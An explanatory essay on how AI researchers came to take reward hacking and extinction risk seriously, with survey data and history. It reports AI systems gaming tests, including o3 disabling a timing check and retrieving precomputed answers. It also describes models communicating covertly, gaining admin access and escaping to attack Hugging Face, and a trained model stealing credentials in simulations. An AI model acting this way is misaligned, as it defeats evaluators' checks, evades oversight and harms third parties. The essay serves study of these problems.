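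Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that the field needed to ground its concerns in real research. In a conversation published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Amodei said he had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them "quite thought provoking", but he thought researchers should stick, for now, to systems like those they were already building. His interest had begun with speech recognisers that did well on clean American speech but terribly on accents and background noise.

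Researchers weren't receptive to Bostrom's version. Conn had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticed researchers insisting that nobody should discuss long-term problems. Yet the same people brought up control and transparency when they described their own work. Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, although seventeen years earlier he had helped analyse why the simulated cyclist rode in circles. He evidently objected only to the scenario people built on that mechanism.

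None of the six was eminent in 2016. Amodei had worked in AI for a couple of years, and Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt were still doctoral students. But the six were insiders backed by famous institutions. Two of them had already written informally about the same problems, in posts that helped inspire the paper. Hobbhahn's academics, who ignored blog posts but took papers seriously, would probably have taken only the paper seriously. Unlike Szegedy's group, Amodei and colleagues credited their predecessors, including Yudkowsky's institute, though they described that work as more philosophical than their own.

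### The boat race

The paper reported no new experiments, but a memorable example followed six months later. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Amodei described a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the program scored 20 per cent more than human players.

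A simple calculation shows why circling can win. Suppose each target is worth $p$ points, a boat can hit $n$ of them on the way to the finish, and a game lasts $T$ seconds. If one circuit of the lagoon takes $\tau$ seconds, the two strategies score

$$R_{\text{finish}} = np \qquad\qquad R_{\text{loop}} = 3p\,\frac{T}{\tau}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the course has 40 targets, play lasts two minutes and each circuit takes 7.5 seconds. The boat that circles then hits 48 targets, compared with 40 for the one that races. A bonus for finishing could fix this if it were worth more than eight targets. But if the game lasted four minutes, circling would yield 96 targets, and the bonus would have to be worth more than 56. A designer who hasn't seen the loop can't know how large to make the bonus.

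The theory from 1999 offers a better repair. Google DeepMind (2020) later used the boat race to explain it. The designer gives every position $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards only changes in that value. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the extra reward over a whole game is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

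If a boat is rewarded for net progress, it gains nothing by returning to where it started, however many circuits it completes. This works for a race because progress is easy to define, but it helps much less when the goal is a useful answer or a well-written program.

The boat example showed the same failure as the cyclist example, so it wasn't scientifically new. But anyone can understand a video of a burning boat going round in circles, and this time the example came with a name and a general explanation.

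### What machine-learning researchers liked to read

Gates and Burns's survey of 28 machine-learning researchers helps show why this style suited its audience. The table gives the full ranking from *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, where a range such as 3–5 means a rough tie.

| Overall | Text | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
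| 2 | Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| 3 | Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| 4 | Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| 5 | Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| 6 | Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | 6–7 | not given | 4–7 |
| 7 | Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
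| 8 | Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Participants commonly complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, but those complaints hardly apply to *Concrete Problems*. Three of that paper's co-authors, Steinhardt, John Schulman and Christiano, are also in the table, in first, fourth and sixth place. Helping to write a respected technical paper didn't guarantee a warm response to all their other work.

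Gates and Burns didn't swap the authors' names, and the texts made different claims, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of style. All participants also read the texts in a set order, so an early one could have affected how they judged the rest.

Liking a text is also different from being persuaded by it. The participants found Cotra's essay about as informative as Russell's but agreed with it less. A researcher could dislike Carlsmith's talk and disagree with most of it but still raise their estimate of the danger from 1 to 5 per cent, or enjoy all of Steinhardt's posts without changing any opinion about safety. Measuring persuasion would have required asking participants for their views before and after each text, and ideally checking a year later whether any of them had changed what they worked on.

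### When researchers took up the warning

*Concrete Problems* has been cited thousands of times, but it covers five problems, so the research that followed is better evidence of which ones interested researchers than the citations are. On the day the paper appeared, OpenAI conceded in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) that many of the problems were "not new" and that many researchers doubted how much safety work was possible yet. By late 2017 a team at DeepMind had built a set of tiny test worlds, including a boat race on a three-by-three grid. In another world, an agent that should be watering tomatoes can step onto a square from which every tomato looks watered, making the square a small version of the delusion box.

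This was quick compared with the previous thirty years. The earlier demonstrations hadn't had this effect, so the rewriting probably helped. But reinforcement learning had also just become much more powerful. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players three months before the paper appeared. Amodei and colleagues suggested that researchers had rarely studied these problems because an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward dangerously.

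The next increase came with training from human feedback, which OpenAI had suggested as a remedy for the boat race. In this method, people compare pairs of outputs, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main system trains to score well with the reward model. This method could be hacked too. In an early experiment in 2017, a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

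Developers later used the method to train chatbots, typically with an objective like this:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_0)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for an answer $y$, and $D$ measures how far the chatbot $\pi$ has moved from the starting model, $\pi_0$. A larger $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ closer to $\pi_0$. Developers include the second term partly because a chatbot that moves too far tends to give answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. Even with this penalty, chatbots learned to write overlong answers and flatter users. Reward hacking had become a practical problem for anyone who built a chatbot, even if they had read nothing about AI safety.

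Theory advanced too. In 2022 Joar Skalse, David Krueger and two colleagues compared a true reward $R$ with a substitute $\tilde{R}$. They called the pair hackable if some change of behaviour, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, raises the expected total of the substitute ($J_{\tilde{R}}$) but lowers that of the true reward ($J_R$):

$$J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi') > J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_R(\pi') < J_R(\pi)$$

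"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (2022) proved that if a system can choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, then raising a substitute reward is guaranteed never to lower the true reward only in trivial cases, such as when both rank every behaviour the same way. The proof doesn't show that hacking will be common or harmful, since a system may never find the bad behaviour. But it supports the argument in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) that hacks are more than individual designers' mistakes.

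The largest increase followed failures in leading models. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described OpenAI's o3 model cheating on programming tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and the scoring system compared the program's output with a correct answer. o3's program searched for the answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the timing check. On another task, o3 cheated in every run.

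METR contrasted o3 with the boat-race program, which had no concept of a race and so couldn't have known it was cheating. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" every time, so it clearly hadn't just misunderstood the task. Instructions barely helped. In one task, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt, in 19 when told to use only methods the designer probably intended, and in 14 when told not to reward hack. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance.

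METR detected cheating in only 0.7 per cent of runs on a broader set of tasks, although it may have missed some cases. The rate was more than 43 times higher on the set where o3 cheated most, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring program there.

Between October 2025 and August 2026, researchers published at least five new benchmarks for reward hacking, a flaw they could now observe in popular products. The wording and messengers of 2016 can't explain why the work grew so much nine years later. The whole field was also growing, but reward hacking would probably not have attracted so many separate benchmarks if it had remained a problem for hypothetical robots.

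The rewriting may still have helped this later work by popularising the name "reward hacking" and an explanation for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) still cites the boat race. The rewriting explains the research's modest start fairly well, and misbehaving products explain most of its growth.

### What laboratories measure, report and change

When Anthropic (2025) introduced Claude Opus 4 that May, it listed reward hacking among the risks it had tested for. Taucher (2025), in *Zulip Chat Archive*, quotes the company's admission that its previous model had tended to make programs pass their tests by writing in the expected answers. Anthropic now publishes such results regularly. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on its report about the Mythos Preview model, gives results for coding problems that no program can solve without cheating, which work much like the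 trip wires of 2016. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of them, compared with 45 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.6. When the instructions discouraged cheating, the rates were 20 per cent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6.

Amodei and Olah helped to found Anthropic, so the company's behaviour isn't an independent test of whether the 2016 paper persuaded anyone. Other companies' behaviour is more informative. OpenAI let METR's classifier search the private reasoning that o3 produced on METR's tasks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an outside assessment of the AI agents they use internally. These companies also have a commercial reason to care about reward hacking, since customers don't want programs that only pretend to work.

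Developers have also changed how they train models. They close loopholes in training tasks and use other models to check a model's written reasoning for cheating. Penalizing the cheating they find is risky, because the model may learn to hide it instead of stopping. Anthropic therefore avoids training on its models' written reasoning. Another method, "inoculation prompting", tells a model during training that exploiting a loophole is acceptable. A model that then exploits the loophole is following instructions, so it seems less likely to learn a general habit of deception. Nobody fully understands why this works, according to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), and the method has gaps.

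None of this has solved the problem. Rogero describes an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems, in which 63 per cent of the successful attempts were judged to have retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Studies conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. Task difficulty seems to matter, since Gui found that attempts to recover the answer were concentrated on the hardest problems. Reinforcement learning may matter too. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 was caught cheating 0.6 per cent of the time and a version with extensive reinforcement learning 13.9 per cent of the time, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats these figures as only suggestive because they come from one family of models. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls current ways of measuring the problem underdeveloped, since they often rely on another AI model to judge the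 reasoning afterwards.

The worst known case came in July 2026. OpenAI's models had spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator access. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It removed the access, patched the flaws and continued training. Days later, Rogero writes, the models found another way to communicate, broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test. OpenAI had responded to the first discovery, so the warning counts as "acted on", but the response wasn't nearly enough.

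### What the respectable version left out

People who had worried about superintelligent machines could object that researchers heeded a different warning from theirs. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. A researcher could accept everything about the cleaning robot, spend years on reward hacking and still think talk of extinction was nonsense. The survey fits this objection, since its most popular text contained little about existential risk. Leaving out that risk could also affect which remedies people look for. Researchers can fix a boat-racing game by closing each loophole as they notice it, but this approach fails if a system can cheat in ways that people can't detect.

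One reply is that the paper left out less than its critics assume. Amodei and colleagues discussed agents that tamper with their own reward. They were especially concerned about cases where a person helps determine the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to "coerce or harm them". They also cited Bostrom, expected the problems to get worse as systems became more capable, and thought that studying mild cases would help with severe ones.

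Later experiments support part of that hope. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, stole credentials, and attacked outside computers to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. Here, learning to cheat on ordinary tasks led to the kind of dangerous behaviour that sounded speculative in 2014.

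But Qi and colleagues found no sign that the model was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond its current task, and it behaved well when there was no obvious grader. The model resembles Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker more than Omohundro's machine, which protects a lasting goal against anyone who tries to change it. So the objection is right about what most researchers accepted in 2016, but wrong if it means that the milder version was a distraction. Even Yudkowsky's institute, which published Rogero's report, now relies on measurements by companies and machine-learning researchers to make its case about reward hacking.

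## Extinction risk: did famous researchers or better models change minds?

Amodei and colleagues got researchers to take reward hacking seriously partly by leaving extinction out. Others kept warning about extinction. Over about twenty years, the leading messengers changed from a self-taught writer to an Oxford philosopher, then to a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and finally to two of the three researchers most responsible for deep learning. The core argument, that a very capable system would have reason to resist a shutdown and might succeed, stayed much the same. If researchers heed warnings because of the messenger's standing, they should have become more receptive with each new messenger. But AI was also improving throughout, which could have had the same effect, so the order of events matters.

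### Messengers before 2023

Yudkowsky, who has no degree, made his case mostly on blogs and through his institute, where few AI researchers would have seen it. Around 2011, someone interviewed about a dozen AI experts for LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. Almost none of the experts shared his view that machines might match people within their lifetimes.

*Diary of a "Doomer"*, a serial memoir that the Montreal professor David Krueger published in 2026, is one of the fullest accounts of what happened next. Krueger joined the field to take part in the boom that AlexNet had started in 2012, so he heard the dismissals as a junior member of the deep-learning camp. His account needs some caution because he now campaigns on AI risk and was losing the arguments he recalls.

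By one account, researchers widely criticised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 and often dismissed it as "philosophy". The word referred partly to Bostrom's profession and partly to his speculative kind of argument. Minsky had dismissed Dreyfus and other philosophical critics in much the same way.

Stuart Russell began speaking about extinction risk at a major AI conference in 2013, before Bostrom's book came out, and in April 2014 he published an article about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. Krueger hoped Russell's involvement would end the claim that no serious researcher was worried. But people around Krueger dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" researcher, a leftover from the era of hand-written rules. The label was unfair, because Russell had worked with Andrew Ng on the 1999 theory of rewards, which is machine learning.

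This episode is consistent with the explanation based on standing, because standing depends on who is listening. Russell was eminent in AI as a whole, but deep-learning researchers were winning contests with methods that most of the field had neglected, so they saw little reason to defer to the wider field. Hawking had even less standing with them, as did Elon Musk, who said in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Their fame got the subject into newspapers but gave researchers no new reason to agree.

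Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars dates from this period. People usually quote it as ridicule, but Ng was also claiming that the problem would arise only in the very distant future, if ever. Yoshua Bengio was more polite and reached nearly the same conclusion. According to Krueger, Bengio moved fairly quickly from calling the concern nonsense to calling it valid and worth a few people's time, but less pressing than other problems. By 2016 open mockery was rarer. Krueger would tell strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and they would say "That's cool" and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they treated him like a cult member.

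An academic who attended a 2017 meeting on AI's future at Asilomar, in California, gives a more sympathetic explanation in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). AI researchers had earned a bad reputation by overpromising, and funding had collapsed during the "AI winters" that followed. Researchers who stayed in the field learned to emphasise rigorous results and avoid predictions. On this view, academics disliked speculation about extinction, whoever it came from, for the same reason they disliked speculation about robot butlers.

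In *Facing ai extinction*, a *New Scientist* article, Krueger (2023) also blamed history, but he thought his colleagues had been too quick to treat outsiders as ignorant when many researchers didn't know the arguments themselves. He criticized his younger self too, who knew the case for extinction risk before 2012 but assumed that researchers must have good reasons for not worrying. He took their silence for considered judgment, when most of them had probably never examined the question.

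Krueger writes in his memoir that the next big change after 2016 came from technology, when language models finally showed the whole field that the problems safety researchers had discussed for more than a decade were real. He had spent those years trying to persuade his colleagues and has no obvious reason to play down persuasion, which makes the claim more believable. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are the best individual cases for testing it.

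### What changed Bengio's and Hinton's minds

Bengio read a good version of the argument by an eminent researcher years before he acted on it. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He understood the reasoning intellectually and became more aware of the risk, but he still thought AI research was on a good path. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He also doubted that anyone could design safety mechanisms for machines before knowing how they would work.

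When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4, released the following March, was visibly better at reasoning, although he thought its basic design had probably not changed. He had spent more than two years working on a way to give neural networks deliberate reasoning, so he could imagine how researchers might add the reasoning it still lacked. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says that the two models led him to cut his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make a powerful AI agent controllable.

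Bengio saw ChatGPT before he did most of his reading on AI risk. ChatGPT removed one objection to Russell's argument, that such machines were too far away to matter, and Bengio had already known the rest of the argument for about four years. ChatGPT didn't try to escape or harm anyone, so it didn't demonstrate the failure Russell had described.

Bengio gave a different emphasis in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He said he knew the arguments but didn't take them seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He credits "love, not fear" with making him change course. The two accounts are compatible, since the models could have changed his forecast and his family could have made him act on it. But he already had children in 2019, so his family alone can't explain why he changed in 2023.

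Hinton had also heard the argument early. In 2015 the *New Yorker* reported that he had told Bostrom that governments would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

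Bengio summarises the technical argument from Hinton's lecture that month. Many copies of a model can learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by exchanging parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People have to share knowledge by talking, at about 39 bits per second, so one person would need about 13,000 years to read out a trillion 16-bit parameters. Hinton reasoned that digital systems will therefore end up well ahead of people if they learn by principles as good as the brain's. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but language models made that premise much easier to believe.

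A messenger's standing is a poor explanation for why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, because hardly anyone in the field outranked them. Self-interest doesn't explain it well either. Bengio told the BBC that the change was hard for someone who had built a career and an identity around the idea that his work was useful to humanity. A 2023 essay on Schneier on Security suggests, more cynically, that the two had fought doubters of neural networks for so long that they were deeply invested in the idea that their creations had no limits, and that saying AI could destroy humanity was the ultimate compliment to their own invention. But that motive would also apply to Yann LeCun, who fought alongside them and has as much claim to the invention, and he isn't alarmed.

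### What the surveys show

In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The one-sentence statement gives no mechanism, probability or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Bengio and Hinton did not reach their opinions independently, since both were reacting to the same few models and Bengio borrowed one of his main arguments from Hinton.

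To find out whether their conversion persuaded other researchers, we need opinions from before and after it. A small research organisation called AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. It ran the survey in 2016, in the summer of 2022 (a few months before ChatGPT) and in the autumn of 2023 (a few months after the statement). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey and compares it with the others.

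| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals covered | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| People who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | about 17% | 15% |
| Median chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that future AI causes extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | not asked | 5% | 5% |
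| The same, but caused by human inability to control AI | not asked | 10% | 10% |
| The same as the second question, but within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% |
| Year by which human-level AI has an even chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Want society to give safety research higher priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

"Human-level" here means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts gave each respondent a random subset of the questions.

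The median answers about extinction risk didn't change between 2022 and 2023, though they should have risen if Hinton and Bengio's standing had changed what researchers believed. Concern even fell by one measure, as the average probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome dropped from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share of people who gave at least 10 per cent dropped from 48 to 38 per cent. More than half of those asked in 2023 said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, though they may have been thinking of the general public.

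At first sight this is equally bad for the idea that better models changed minds, since ChatGPT also arrived between the two surveys. Researchers did notice the models. Their forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years closer in about fourteen months, after moving by one year in the previous six. They just didn't raise their estimates of the danger to match. But most of the extinction questions would have missed a change like Bengio's. Ignoring any danger from weaker systems, the chance of extinction by year $t$ is roughly

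$$P(\text{extinct by } t) = P(\text{human-level AI by } t) \times P(\text{extinct by } t \mid \text{human-level AI by } t)$$

A researcher might think human-level AI would carry a 5 per cent risk of extinction soon after it arrives, and then raise their estimate of the chance of getting it within 20 years from 20 to 60 per cent. Their estimate of the extinction risk over those 20 years would triple, from 1 to 3 per cent, but they would still answer 5 per cent if AI Impacts asked about the long-run effects of human-level AI. Bengio's own account is mostly about dates, and the survey answers that changed were also about dates. AI Impacts asked one question with a time limit, but only in 2023, so there is nothing to compare it with.

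Both explanations fit the last row of the table less well. Support for more safety research rose by 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT and before Hinton's and Bengio's warnings. It rose by only one point over the next year, when both came. During the earlier rise, safety researchers were publishing technical papers at mainstream conferences, and language models were improving without much public notice. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly enough to include making models easier to interpret, so a respondent could want more of it without worrying about extinction.

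The 2016 column is the most surprising, because the median researcher already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent in the years when Ng was joking about Mars. (*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that the same survey's medians were 25 per cent for a good outcome and 20 for an extremely good one.) Few people would board an aeroplane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing, so the researchers who changed the subject when Krueger told them about his work may well have thought that he had a point, even though they didn't treat it as their problem. Hinton and Bengio may have made it more respectable to discuss an opinion that many people already held, and a survey of private opinions wouldn't detect that.

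### Objections to the surveys

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints about the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which had received money from funders connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in extinction risk. Thomas Dietterich, the former NIPS chair who had criticised Marcus, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected that some required respondents to assume human-level AI will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions gave no mechanism for extinction and he thought such talk drew attention from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that busy senior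 people ignore emailed survey invitations, as she had.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in the same article that the public should know whether most AI researchers consider the risk real. She answered the criticisms at more length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Much of the money raised for the survey was for paying respondents, typically $50 each, so that people who weren't interested in the subject would answer too. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 95 per cent of those who answered a question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 per cent.

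That last point is the best answer to the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the sample. It isn't decisive, because 85 per cent of the researchers invited never replied, and nobody knows what they think. Dietterich's objection about assuming human-level AI is correct for one of the four questions. The other three were about "future AI advances" or future advanced AI, and the answers were similar.

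The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. The median estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction through AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Presumably, mentioning a cause makes extinction easier to imagine. In a related study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates lowered their estimates of AI risk by nearly six orders of magnitude after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that people who mean a tiny number would write 0 or 1, not 5, and that researchers who have thought hard about the question give somewhat higher numbers. That's reasonable, but "5 per cent" is probably best read as "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out". Some respondents may also have been thinking of a permanent loss of human power rather than literal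 extinction.

These weaknesses matter less for a comparison across years, because AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions each time and had similar backers. The venues changed in 2023, but Grace and colleagues saw no notable effect on opinion. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

### Ignorance or disagreement?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides a check on Krueger's complaint that AI researchers often don't know the arguments. It surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, about what they knew and believed. Only 21 per cent knew the idea of "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This claim, which is central to the extinction argument, is that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Another 63 per cent had never heard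 of the idea or had only heard its name.

Seventy-seven per cent of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", and 42 per cent that human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so some people must have held both kinds of view. Field found that the answers tended to fall into two groups. One reflects a view of AI as a tool that people can always turn off, and the other a view of AI as an agent that may prevent them from doing so.

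People who knew the safety literature were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than real disagreement. The data support this only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and many of the most knowledgeable participants came from a safety fellowship.

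Field also had each participant read one of four texts: Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. Readers found Russell's the most convincing. But none of the texts clearly changed what people believed, and the warnings had little more effect than the *WIRED* article. Because 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 per text, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The result still resembles Bengio's experience with Russell's book, which he found sensible and then set aside.

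*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute study in which 22 people spent weeks reading and arguing about the risk from AI. The concerned group, all experts on the subject, gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study, which suggests that ignorance was not the main reason they disagreed.

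The groups then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was a verdict from independent evaluators on whether AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected it to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. They disagreed much more about the long run, and about how quickly the world changes and how readily it adapts. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of AI doing severe harm to humanity at 30 per cent and the concerned group put it at 40. Both groups knew the arguments and had listened to each other, so ignorance and snobbery do not explain their remaining disagreement well.

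### LeCun and the limits of prestige

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same body of work. Field cites LeCun as putting the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at effectively zero. A researcher who deferred to the most eminent people in deep learning would therefore have to choose between 20 per cent and nearly zero. Anyone can cite an eminent researcher on either side, which may be one reason the survey medians did not change.

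The three men also saw the same models but interpreted them differently, so the models can't be the whole explanation either. LeCun considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, so impressive ones gave him no reason to think dangerous machines were close. Bengio had believed that deliberate reasoning was the missing ingredient, and he saw GPT-4 improving at it. Each fitted the evidence to a theory he had held for years. Bengio's theory has done better since then, because today's models do reason. But that settles only how capable AI would become, and LeCun could still be right that people will control it.

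### Tone and argument in the 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky, the first to give this warning, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, who runs his institute. The book became a bestseller and argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everybody. Yudkowsky still had little standing with most academics, but his conclusion had far more eminent supporters than in 2011.

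Remarks about Yudkowsky's manner are easy to find. One reader commenting on a review in The Argument, a magazine, wanted to share the review with friends who would find Yudkowsky himself "offputting". Another criticised the reasoning, saying that the comparison with humans' superiority over less intelligent things relied on specific cases that don't generalise. Neither was writing as an AI researcher. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety research group Redwood Research, called the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience. He already agreed that the danger was serious, but he disliked the last part, and the thesis didn't persuade him because he thought the book neglected crucial counterarguments.

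The book's certainty is hard to classify as tone or content. China Daily (2026) gave the title as an example of concern that had "gone to extremes", which could be a complaint about either. Two years earlier Bengio had written that expressing certainty of doom is incompatible with an open mind, and had said the same of ridiculing the danger as science fiction. A researcher who thinks the risk is 5 per cent will think a book that puts it close to 100 is wrong, however polite its tone. In the 2023 survey only about one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25 per cent or more. Yudkowsky's tone may put some readers off, but a gentler book with the same thesis would have met most of the same disagreement.

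### After the famous names had spoken

Events since 2023 also help separate the effect of the messengers from that of the models. Hinton's reputation grew, and he won a Nobel prize in 2024. In interviews introduced by Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, he says the biggest change in recent years is that "people who are hard to dismiss" now call AI dangerous. Yet attention to the warning fell. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, and White House officials declared that the pessimists had been wrong. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* looked back at 2023 as a time that had passed. People's impression of the technology had changed, although the messengers were as eminent as ever.

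After the models improved sharply, the warnings returned, and they came from people who were building the models. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "a real risk" that progress will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. In September, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar fears, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all*, identifies him as Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, and says he meant within the next decade. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, describes support for Hubinger from figures in the field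 who were much better known than he was. Among them was Paul Christiano of the *Concrete Problems* group, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

Opinion in the wider field may have moved too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35 per cent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The surveys asked different questions of different people, so the gap could be misleading, but it is consistent with better models having changed minds.

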